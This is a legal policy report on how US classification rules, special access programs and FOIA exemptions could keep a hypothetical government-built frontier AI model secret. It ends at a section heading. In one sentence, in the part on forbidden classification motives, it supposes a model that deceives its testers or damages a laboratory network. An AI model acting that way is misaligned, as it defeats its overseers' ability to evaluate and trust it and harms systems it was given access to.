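# Legal tools for keeping dual-use technology secret, and whether they could cover a government-built frontier AI model

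## What would have to be kept secret, and the kinds of law available

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. Nuclear fission is the standard example, since both power stations and bombs rely on it. Encryption software, some biological research and advanced artificial intelligence are also dual-use. United States law gives the federal government several separate ways to keep such technology secret, most of them older than modern AI. Whether they would work on AI is unsettled. An especially good test case is a government-built frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Could the government lawfully keep the model and the methods behind it from companies and citizens?

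As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a government-built frontier model. The closest projects belong to the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes as an effort to double scientific productivity within a decade. The closest of these is Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientists that the department is developing with the company Arcee.

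*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects several calls for a larger government effort. A congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and in February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is misguiding policy, and notes that for now the heads of a few companies decide which models to release. In a three-hour workshop for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated how likely a government-led project is to produce the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their central estimate was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. That range is very wide, but even 11% is high enough to make the legal question worth answering in advance.

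### The example project and its parts

Suppose that federal staff and a private contractor train a frontier model at a Department of Energy laboratory. Officials decide when training starts and stops, and the government keeps the finished model. The contractor brings its own engineers and some code it wrote before the contract began, so some of the project's material did not start out as government property. This report applies each legal tool to this example.

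Genesis-Science-1 involves much the same participants but has the opposite aim. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the computing power and will train the model and prepare it for release, working jointly with the Department of Energy and its laboratories. The Department of Energy (2026) then intends to publish the weights for anyone to use. A federal laboratory's involvement or federal funding does not make a model secret by default, so someone has to decide to keep it secret and find a law that allows it.

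"The model" is also several things at once, and they leak in different ways.

The model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Arcee's own Trinity Large has 400 billion of them, according to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*. At two bytes per number, they take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody could memorise them, and nobody is likely to arrive at the same numbers independently, though a rival with enough computing power might train a different set that does the same job. The department writes in the same document that laboratories want to hold weights themselves so they can run the model on their own machines, keep one version for years and adapt it to a special field, without depending on an outside supplier. A thief would want the weights for the same reasons.

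The code consists of training code, which produces the weights, and inference code, which runs the finished model. Both are text files far smaller than the weights, and an insider can copy them in moments. An engineer who left without a copy would not remember every line but would remember the design well enough to write a working substitute, and outsiders regularly write their own versions.

The code is based on research ideas, such as a better way to choose training data or a change to the training procedure that halves its cost. Some of these ideas can be stated in a sentence, so a person can remember one and take it elsewhere without meaning to. Another laboratory working on the same problem may also reach the same idea on its own (independent rediscovery).

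Data is bulky, easy to copy and impossible to remember in detail. How easily an outsider could reassemble it depends on its source. Anyone can collect public web pages. But for Genesis-Science-1, the department plans to reconstruct real research workflows from national laboratories, with their logs, partial results and failures, and no company could gather those from public sources.

Staff know-how is what employees have learned but never fully written down, such as which warning signs mean a training run is about to fail. A rival would struggle to copy it as a file but could very easily acquire it by hiring the staff. It still seems scarce. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that people outside the frontier companies have a poor understanding of what drives AI progress, whether better data, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and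 reward) or sheer size. Code, methods and know-how together make up the project's techniques, as distinct from its weights.

A competitor can also copy the model by training a second one to imitate its outputs, which every user receives. This practice is known as distillation, and even an imperfect copy can be useful. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) concerns an allegation that Chinese developers already do this to American models for military purposes. The government could prevent it by letting no outsider query the model, but the model would then lose most of its civilian value.

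The last item is the bare fact that something works. It takes one sentence to pass on, and nobody who hears it can unlearn it. The Army kept the purpose of the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme, from nearly everyone until 6 August 1945. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb was possible and that money spent on building one would not be wasted. A published test score can likewise show other developers that an AI method works.

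Somebody has to take the weights or the laboratory's private data for them to leak, so guards and locked-down computers can do much to protect them. Staff carry ideas and know-how home in their heads every evening, so keeping these secret depends far more on law, even though law protects them less easily.

### From self-censorship to statute

American secrecy about nuclear fission began without any law to enforce it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might follow. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist then at Columbia University, began pressing colleagues to hold back their results so that Nazi Germany could not use them. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, they proposed that physicists send papers to the journals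 as usual, to establish who had been first, and ask the editors to delay printing them. The editors agreed, but the scheme failed that year, partly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and partly because some American physicists did not see the need.

The government left the censorship of fission research to the scientists. In April 1940 an admiral observing a meeting of the federal uranium committee suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard and others had already begun withholding papers. In June Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, organised a committee of scientists to read papers on fission before publication and send the sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers. The withheld papers would appear later under their original dates, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

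One of the withheld papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The result meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water instead, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that knowing the American result might have changed the German programme significantly, though this is a guess. The episode does show how fragile such a secret is, since it kept its value only because German scientists botched an experiment they were able to perform.

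Formal controls followed within weeks. The National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt approved in June 1940 to bring civilian scientists into weapons work, required an oath of allegiance from its members and staff and signed secrecy pledges from its chief investigators. It also told people only what their task required. Quist traces this rule to the civilian scientists who ran the committee and wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret, though scientists working on the bomb later complained about the rule and blamed the military for it. The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and applied the rule more strictly. For the first time in the United States, rigorous controls on information covered many employees of private companies and universities as well as government employees. The example project would have the same mixed workforce.

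After the war, Congress had to replace these arrangements. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found that line very hard to draw. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore restricted nearly all atomic energy information from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government. Congress added a peacetime export control statute in 1949 and the Invention Secrecy Act, which covers patent applications, in 1951.

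Any law on AI secrets would face McMahon's difficulty, probably in a worse form. Turning a discovery in nuclear physics into a weapon took years of work and enormous factories. In machine learning, putting a research idea to use may take only a few lines of code, and the main remaining obstacle is computing power, which several companies already own.

### Where secrecy law comes from and whom it reaches

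Secrecy obligations in the United States come from four kinds of legal instrument. Congress can pass a statute, which can bind everyone in the country as far as the Constitution allows. The President can issue an executive order, which directs executive branch officials. A later president can revoke it, and it has little force against private citizens unless a statute or contract backs it. Executive Order 13526, for example, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A contract binds the people who sign it. Finally, a judge can grant an injunction, a court order that forbids named parties to do something and is enforced by fines or jail for contempt.

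In practice officials use these together. For example, an executive order requires a laboratory engineer to sign an agreement before getting access, and a criminal statute applies if the engineer leaks.

For the example project, a person's relationship to the secret matters just as much. The government needs very little legal power if it only keeps a file of weights on its own computers, and its lawyers would spend their time resisting demands for release. It needs more power to bind the people it has let in, such as federal staff and the contractor's engineers, but they agreed to conditions in return for access, and courts generally hold them to that agreement.

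Some people who could reveal the secrets would never have signed an agreement with the government. A graduate student might independently discover the project's best training method, or a reporter might receive a leaked description of it. Only a statute or an injunction could bar either of them from disclosing the method, and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits both tools.

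The main obstacle is the doctrine of prior restraint. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, and American courts are far more hostile to such orders than to punishment afterwards. To protect a technical secret, the government would most want a prior restraint, because punishment comes too late. Imprisoning the person who posted the weights does not remove them from the computers of everyone who downloaded them.

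In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat a scheme for classifying private AI research as a "classic" prior restraint. Such a restraint is presumed unconstitutional, and the government can overcome that presumption only by showing that the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. It would be hard to show that a danger is "immediate" if it depends on what a future model might do. Mark and Scher are more hopeful about a licensing system for releasing models, which they think courts would probably accept as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards, but they conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to create one. They have these doubts about classifying research even though they both favour restricting dangerous AI.

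Mark and Scher also argue that the First Amendment likely protects algorithms, which people use to communicate ideas to one another, but likely does not protect weights. Their argument relies on 1990s litigation over encryption software, which they acknowledge set no binding precedent, so the question is not settled. If they are right, weights are the part of the example project whose publication the government could most easily forbid, and they are also the easiest part to secure physically. Research ideas are hard to contain physically, and the Constitution would likely protect the people who discuss them too.

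### Four questions for every tool

Since the tools differ so much, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What information does it cover? A rule about weapon designs may miss a general-purpose model altogether.
2. Whose information is it? Some tools reach only what the government owns or controls, others what a private person discovered alone.
3. Who is bound? It may be officials, people who signed an agreement, the parties to a lawsuit or everyone.
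4. What is the remedy, and how long does it last? Losing a job, going to prison and obeying an injunction are very different threats, and some secrecy expires on a fixed date while some has no end.

Breit's committee of 1940 is a simple example of voluntary secrecy. Papers on nuclear fission were to be withheld until they could safely appear. They were the scientists' own work, and the government had no claim on them. A physicist who published anyway would have broken no law and faced only the anger of colleagues. The arrangement worked for a while because few people were able to make the discoveries, many of them knew one another, and they feared the same enemy. AI researchers are far more numerous and work for rival companies in rival countries, so the example project could not rely on them to keep its secrets voluntarily.

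## Classifying the government's own information

Officials who wanted to keep the example project secret would start with classification, because they could apply it on the first day without approval from Congress or a court. A classified document is labeled Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and only people the government has approved may see it. The rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009.

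Executive Order 13526 has lasted unusually long. In 1997 a commission authorised by Congress, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), found that for fifty years a new classification order had followed every change of party in the White House except Kennedy's. Some of these orders reversed the previous one outright. Executive Order 13526 has stayed in force through three changes of party, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that anyone had amended or replaced it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) treated it as current a year earlier. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), published in August by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, cites it as the source of the rules, and none of the notices ISOO has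 listed since then mentions a successor. A separate order of March 2025 required agencies to check whether they were classifying too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) submitted its review that June, but the reviews have not led to new rules.

### Four conditions and two kinds of decision

An official may classify something for the first time only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The person deciding is an "original classification authority". This means the President, the Vice President, an agency head or other official whom the President has designated, or someone who holds the power by written delegation.
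2. The United States government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
3. It falls within one of eight subject categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Most of the eight categories concern traditional secrets such as military plans, intelligence sources, codes and dealings with foreign governments. Two others don't mention AI but are broad enough to include a frontier model. One is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the other is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures, projects or plans relating to national security.

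Information is labelled Confidential if its disclosure would be expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". The order defines damage as harm to the national defence or foreign relations, but it doesn't explain how to tell serious harm from exceptionally grave harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper calls the central phrase vague and wants Congress to require a strict definition. On paper, an official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

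Few people make these original decisions. Nearly everyone else does derivative classification, which means copying existing markings onto new material that repeats, summarises or rephrases something already secret. They usually work from a classification guide, a document that lists which facts about a project are secret, at what level and for how long. The Secretary of Energy or a delegate could approve a guide for the example project that makes every saved copy of the weights Secret for ten years. An engineer who saved a new copy would then mark it Secret without asking anyone.

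In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. That is roughly 840 derivative decisions for each original one. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) stopped reporting the totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Derivative classification would make secrecy workable for a project that produces thousands of files a day, but it would also spread any mistake in the original classification guide to every file marked from it.

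### The ownership condition

The ownership condition limits the order more than any other term. A model that a start-up trains with its own money on its own computers meets no part of the condition, however dangerous the model may be. The condition is also built into the order's definition of "information", so no other clause can be read to cover material that fails it. To classify the start-up's model, officials would first have to buy it, pay for the work or gain control of it by agreement.

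NASA's *Proprietary information*, a rule dating from 1979, shows how an agency handles material it may lack jurisdiction to classify. If NASA decides to support a company's proposal, officials apply the ordinary classification criteria. If NASA declines a proposal but thinks it would merit classification were it under the government's jurisdiction, NASA does not classify it. Instead, officials normally explain to the company why it should protect the proposal, and they look for another agency whose security interests the proposal touches. They then tell the company to treat the proposal as though it were classified while that agency prepares an advisory opinion. If they can't find such an agency, they tell the company that the proposal is outside NASA's jurisdiction for classification purposes and should go to the director of ISOO.

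Section 1.3(e) of the order sets a procedure for people who work with the government but have no power to classify. If an employee, contractor, licensee, certificate holder or grantee produces something they believe requires classification, they must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise and authority. The agency then has 30 days to decide. In the example project, one of the contractor's engineers might find a training method that halves the cost of the next model. If she believes it requires classification, she may not discuss it at a conference while she waits for the agency's decision.

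This procedure is much too narrow to reach the whole AI industry, even though leading AI companies hold federal contracts. The duty depends on what the engineer herself believes, so someone who honestly sees no security problem has nothing to refer. The agency must still satisfy all four conditions before it classifies anything. If a company supplies chatbots to one department under contract, a discovery it makes in unrelated research that it paid for itself does not become the government's.

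The contractor's older code is a harder case because the government neither owns it nor commissioned it. The copy on the laboratory's computers is arguably under government control, and any version that the project team rewrote was produced for the government. Officials could classify both, along with the fact that the project relies on this code. They would have a much weaker basis for classifying the original copy at the contractor's headquarters, which the company may already have licensed to customers. Much would depend on the contract, and a careful government lawyer would use it to settle the question before work began.

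### The example project, part by part

The order covers documentary material "regardless of its physical form or characteristics", which includes a file of weights. The government clearly owns the weights, since federal staff and a paid contractor produced them. Marking them is slightly awkward because the order requires each document to show which portions are classified and which are not, and nobody could say which of several hundred billion numbers hold the secret information. Officials would have to mark the whole file or ask ISOO for a temporary waiver.

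Describing the damage might be more difficult. If several companies already sell models of the same quality, a foreign government gains little by stealing this one. The argument for secrecy is much stronger if the model is well ahead of what companies offer, or if its makers trained it for weapons work or on secret data. Officials would have some support from a presidential memo of June 2026, which directed national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). An official who wrote that theft would help an adversary build cyberweapons would probably have described the damage well enough.

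The government can classify new code with few problems, except where it includes the contractor's older material. It can also classify research ideas and staff know-how, because the order defines information to include "any knowledge that can be communicated". Even an unwritten rule of thumb about choosing training data can therefore be Secret. Classification would bind the staff who learned the rule inside the project, but not an outsider who worked it out alone.

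Evaluation results may be the easiest part to classify, since they describe a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities almost by definition. There is a precedent in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 White House executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Its section on deploying frontier models requires several departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The government can own a test result without owning the model. If federal testers found that a company's model could break into power-grid software, they could classify their findings, and the company could still sell the model.

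The order is much harder to apply to a model's outputs. Derivative classification includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified, which a model trained on secret documents might do. But the order assumes that a named person recognises the secret and applies the marking, and a model can answer thousands of questions before anyone reads a reply. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the Pentagon intends to train copies of companies' models on classified data inside a secure data centre. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, saw a risk in sharing one such model across the whole department, because it could show classified information to staff without the right access.

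A model trained only on public data might still produce something dangerous, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software. There would be no existing secret to copy a marking from, so an official would need to make an original classification decision or have foreseen the case in a classification guide. The guide could treat every output as Secret, but that would end civilian use of the model. Current guidance is little help. ISOO's (2026) March notice on classified information and AI bars staff from entering classified material into systems that are connected to the internet or otherwise not approved for it, but has no rule for classifying weights or outputs.

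The project's methods might also consist largely of public techniques. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standards for classification and is not apparent from the items separately. For example, there might be forty published training techniques, most of which interfere with one another at large scale. If the project's engineers spent a year discovering that eleven of them work well together in a particular order, officials could classify that combination because none of the forty papers reveals it.

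Anyone could still read and discuss all forty papers, and a company that tried enough combinations could lawfully arrive at the same recipe. An official also could not use the clause to classify a folder merely because it is a convenient collection, and would have to explain what the combination reveals.

### Special access programs

A person may ordinarily see classified information if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement and they have a "need-to-know", meaning that they require the particular information for authorised government work. For its most sensitive material, the project could use a special access program, which adds further safeguards for a specific class of information. The Secretary of Energy is one of the few officials who may create such a program, so the department running the example project could set one up itself.

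The Secretary would have to find both that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access criteria are not enough. Attempts by a foreign intelligence service to steal the weights would be good evidence for the finding. The Secretary or principal deputy must then review the program every year. ISOO's director normally has access to the program to inspect it, though the department may limit ISOO's access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive.

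The order limits special access programs to a "reasonably small" number of people, which is a practical difficulty because a frontier model may need hundreds of researchers, engineers and data-centre staff. The department could put only the weights and the most valuable training methods inside the program and use ordinary classification for everything else. Researchers would then be unable to discuss some of their problems with colleagues outside the program, a complaint that scientists on the wartime bomb project also made. A special access program also tightens control only over people and information already inside the classification system, so it places no new restrictions on a company that rediscovers the method.

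### What the order forbids

The order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security.

Officials breach the competition ban only if they classify information "in order to" restrain competition. Keeping the example model off the market would affect competition, since companies could not build products on it and existing AI companies would be spared a cheap or free rival. But if officials sincerely fear theft by a foreign army, these side effects do not make the classification improper.

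The department would violate the order if it kept the training methods Secret after the security concern had passed so that its contractor remained the only company able to bid for the next model. It would also be a violation if officials withheld the weights because established AI companies had lobbied against a free competitor. The motive would be hard to prove in either example, since the official only has to record a concise reason that cites a subject category, and the category for scientific and technological matters would cover both cases. The order also has no test for mixed motives, such as a sincere fear of espionage combined with a wish to protect a favoured supplier.

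The ban on classifying information to conceal error raises the same problem. If the model deceived its testers or damaged a laboratory network, a report on the incident might reveal a weakness that an adversary could exploit, and might also reveal that managers had ignored a warning. Officials could lawfully classify the report to keep the weakness secret but not to hide the managers' mistake, and outsiders could not tell which reason had mattered.

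Nobody can enforce these bans in court through the order alone, because section 6.2(d) states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States or its officials. A rival company could send a complaint to ISOO, which has a duty to consider complaints from outside the government. ISOO's director may require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. The agency can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime. (Lawsuits for government records rest on a separate statute and do allow judges some review.)

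Insiders have a better route, because the order encourages and expects people with authorised access to challenge a classification they believe in good faith is improper. Agencies must offer review by an impartial official or panel and protect the challenger from retribution. An engineer at the contractor could use this procedure and, if she lost, appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel includes senior officials from the National Archives, the Justice, Defense and State departments, and the offices of the National Security Advisor and the intelligence director. Its declassification rulings bind the whole government, and an agency can appeal only to the President.

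The appeals panel is slow, though. According to ISOO, it had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline for an initial response or a final decision. If an engineer challenged a model's classification, the model could easily be obsolete before she got an answer.

Officials who classify something in violation of the order, even negligently, can face a reprimand, suspension without pay or dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2010 Congress also required inspectors general to assess how their agencies apply classification policy. Harper still wants new financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, which suggests she does not think the present sanctions deter them.

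### Basic research and the passage of time

Section 1.7(b) bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A general theorem about why neural networks learn would probably qualify. The status of a cheap new training method is much less clear, because it might be both a contribution to basic science and the project's most valuable military secret. The order does not define basic research, so officials would face the same difficulty that Senator McMahon had with nuclear physics. In practice, they could probably treat the project's research as "clearly related" to national security, because a government frontier project would presumably exist for national security reasons.

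The time limits look stricter, and under section 1.5(d), "No information may remain classified indefinitely". Officials must set a date or event for declassification when they first classify something. If they cannot identify an earlier one, the default is ten years, and they may choose up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Two kinds of information are exempt from the ten- and 25-year limits: anything that would clearly reveal the identity of a human intelligence source, and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction.

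Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless an exemption applies. An agency head may exempt information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, harm American codes or weaken the use of state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system. Most exempted records must then be declassified at 50 years, and an agency that wants to go past 75 needs the appeals panel's formal approval. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon, or one built into a missile defence system, could plausibly qualify for the longer periods, but a general scientific model would have difficulty qualifying.

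The government could meet all of these deadlines and still keep the example project's model secret for its entire useful life, because a frontier model stays at the frontier for far less than ten years. The requirement that officials declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standards for classification ought to matter more. If companies overtook the model after 18 months, disclosing it might no longer cause any damage that an official could describe. But someone would have to notice this and act on it, and the record with older secrets is discouraging. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) discusses records of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission wanted these records released, but they were still classified as their 25-year deadline approached.

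If the department published the weights, it would be difficult to make them secret again. The agency head could reclassify them only on finding that this was necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage, and only if the government could reasonably recover them without drawing undue attention to them. The government could not recover a file that thousands of people had downloaded. A leak would not automatically declassify the weights, so government staff might have to keep treating them as secret even if anyone else could find them online.

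### The President's power and Congress's

Nearly every appeal under the order ends with the President, who can also rewrite the order, so the model would stay secret only as long as the President wanted it to. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* that in July 2026 President Trump gave his acting intelligence chief very wide freedom to release secrets, and that a former official warned this could expose cyber exploits and get people killed. A president could presumably allow the release of the example model too.

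The law is unsettled on whether Congress could take away some of this power. Franklin Roosevelt relied on a specific statute when he issued the first presidential order on classification in 1940. Later presidents have cited the Constitution and statutes in general, and since 1988 their lawyers have relied heavily on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

Thomas Egan lost a labourer's job with the Navy after it denied him a security clearance. As the Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* records, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had statutory authority to review the substance of that denial. The Court held that it did not. In explaining its decision, the Court remarked that the President's authority to classify information and control access to it comes primarily from the role of commander in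 chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

Administrations of both parties need only part of that sentence to claim independence from Congress, but the sentence was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed more than 180 judicial decisions that used *Egan*. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported his view that the case settled a narrow question about what Congress had intended, and that its wider language caused confusion about the extent of executive power.

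There are good reasons to side with Fisher. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court supported its remark about presidential power by citing a page of *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961) that places control of access to a military base within the constitutional powers of both Congress and the President. *Egan* also describes judges as reluctant to intervene in national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Court had suggested that Congress could require new classification procedures or establish its own, subject to whatever limits executive privilege might impose. Congress has done this for nuclear information through the Atomic Energy Act, and Executive Order 13526 expressly gives way to that statute.

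Presidents have still resisted smaller intrusions. A 2017 spending law required the executive branch to give Congress 30 days' notice before starting a new special access program. On signing it, President Trump wrote that he expected to give notice in most situations "as a matter of comity" (courtesy), but that he might sometimes have to act first. Congress has also been cautious. When it set minimum standards for security clearances in 1994, the members who negotiated the final text said they did not mean to affect the President's authority over clearances. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the Supreme Court has never directly decided how far Congress may constrain the executive in this area.

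In 1997, a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged Congress to establish the classification system by statute. Congress largely ignored the advice, so the courts have had little occasion to decide how far Congress can control classification. The White House would probably not resist a law that made advanced government AI secret, since it would add to powers that presidents already claim. If Congress instead ordered the Department of Energy to publish the example model's weights over the President's objection, the outcome would depend on how far *Egan* reaches and is hard to predict.

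## Requests, lawsuits and Congress as routes to release

Anyone can ask for the example model under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. The act lets any person request a federal agency's records without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. A requester who doesn't get the records can sue.

Suppose a small AI company asks the Department of Energy for the model's weights and training code. The department should decide within 20 working days, though agencies often take longer. If it refuses, the company can appeal within the department and then sue in federal district court, where the department has to justify its refusal. It normally does so with sworn statements and a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents and names the exemption claimed for it. If the project's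 existence were classified, the department could decline to say whether it had such records.

This process can take longer than a frontier model stays useful. In December 1993 John Gilmore asked the same department for CLERVER, video-conferencing software from Sandia National Laboratories, and its source code. He planned to put everything on the internet. The department refused in May 1994 and rejected his appeal that June, and he sued in January 1995. In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), Judge Orrick ruled against him on the software, more than four years after his request.

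### Is a model an "agency record"?

FOIA covers only "agency records", a phrase the Act originally left undefined. A 1996 amendment clarified that electronic records count, so model weights are not excluded for being a computer file. Courts have had more trouble deciding whether something is an agency record based on who holds it and what kind of thing it is.

In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a publisher sought the tax rulings that government lawyers had received from courts. The Supreme Court ordered their release and set two conditions for an agency record. The agency must have created or obtained the material, and must control it when the request arrives. Control means that the material came into the agency's possession in the legitimate conduct of its duties. The example weights easily meet both conditions, since federal staff helped train the model and the department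 keeps it.

In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Court that FOIA applies to records an agency has obtained, not to those it could have obtained. The case concerned data from a diabetes study that private researchers had run with federal grants. The government had a right to take permanent custody of the data but had never exercised that right. Under this rule, if the example project's contractor kept the training code on its own servers, the department might have nothing to release.

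Leaving records with a contractor might not exempt them from FOIA. Orrick read *Forsham* to mean that records the government owns by contract are agency records wherever they are stored, and Sandia's contracts made most records of its work government property. Since 2007, FOIA has also covered records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management. Much would depend on the wording of the contract.

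The company's biggest difficulty would be an appeals court ruling about a medical database, *SDC Development Corporation v. F. David Mathews* (1976). The National Library of Medicine had spent $10 million compiling computer tapes that indexed two million articles, and it sold a full set for $50,000. SDC instead filed a FOIA request and enclosed $500 for copying. Judge Kennedy ruled that the tapes were not agency records. He reasoned that Congress had passed FOIA mainly to let people see how agencies are organised and make decisions, whereas these tapes were a valuable product that the library existed to sell.

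Model weights are also an expensive product, and they contain very little information about how the Department of Energy makes decisions. But Kennedy relied on a statute that let the library charge for its services, and he noted that secrecy was not a danger because the library already distributed the material widely. Neither point would help the department justify withholding a secret model.

*Gilmore* is worse for the company. The department had let Sandia claim copyright in CLERVER and kept only a licence to use it, so Orrick found that the department did not control the software. He also found that Sandia was not an agency. These two findings would not protect government-owned weights. But he added that CLERVER would not have been an agency record even if the department had owned and controlled it, because the software revealed nothing about how the department made decisions.

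Another district court would not have to follow Orrick's ruling, and there are good reasons not to. Neither of the Supreme Court's two conditions in *Tax Analysts* requires a record to reveal how an agency works. In a 1993 case that Orrick distinguished, a court treated a health agency's software as a record because people needed it to understand the agency's data. The training code may therefore have a better chance than the weights of counting as a record, since it might show which data officials excluded and which requests they decided the model should refuse. If the department used the model to rank grant applications, the weights would also become much more relevant to its decisions.

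### The exemptions

If the court accepts that the weights and code are agency records, the department must fit them into an exemption.

Exemption 1 covers material that is "in fact properly classified" under an executive order. If an authorised official had classified the weights under the criteria in the previous section, the department would probably win on this exemption alone. The department would have to release any code it could reasonably separate from the secret parts, but nobody could usefully divide the weights into secret and releasable parts.

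The exemption can also protect a model that was unclassified when the request arrived. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, an agency may classify a record after someone requests it if the record meets the usual criteria for classification, the agency considers each document individually, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official takes part in or directs the decision. The company's request could therefore prompt the department to classify the model.

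Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The statute whose wording fits best is 10 U.S.C. 130, which lets the Secretary of Defense withhold unclassified technical data with a military or space application if exporting it lawfully requires a licence or other approval. The definition of technical data includes software that could be used or adapted to design or operate military equipment. A model that designs missile parts could well qualify, but whether a general-purpose model would is more arguable.

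The Defense Secretary also cannot use the statute to protect data that anyone may export under a general licence or exemption. There is a precedent for requiring a licence for a model, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend two models. But the statute protects only data that the Department of Defense possesses or controls. The example model belongs to the Department of Energy, which cannot use the Defense Secretary's power merely because its model would interest the armed forces. The two departments could get around this by giving the Department of Defense control of the project.

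A federal technology-transfer law might be more useful to the Department of Energy. The law encourages laboratories to share inventions with industry, but it also lets an agency withhold some results of a cooperative research agreement with a company for up to five years. This applies to results that would count as trade secrets or confidential commercial information if the company had supplied them. The department could try to structure the example project as such an agreement, and five years would be longer than the model would stay at the frontier.

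Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes companies but not the federal government. Code the contractor wrote before the project began is an obvious candidate. Orrick also held that the department could have withheld CLERVER under the exemption if it had been a record. The Department of Justice described his ruling as the first to recognise expressly that releasing valuable copyrighted software would cause competitive harm. The Supreme Court later made the exemption easier to use, holding in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that the government need not prove substantial competitive harm if the owner customarily keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

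The department could not use Exemption 4 to withhold weights that its own staff produced, at least if releasing them would not expose the contractor's secrets. Suppose federal staff trained an unclassified model on public data without a company partner. If the department could not describe any harm to national security from disclosing the model, it could not lawfully classify it. To withhold it, the department would have to argue that the model is a product and therefore not an agency record, or persuade Congress to pass a new exemption. This is the main gap in the government's power to withhold models, though it mostly covers those the government has the least reason to hide.

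### How judges review a secrecy stamp

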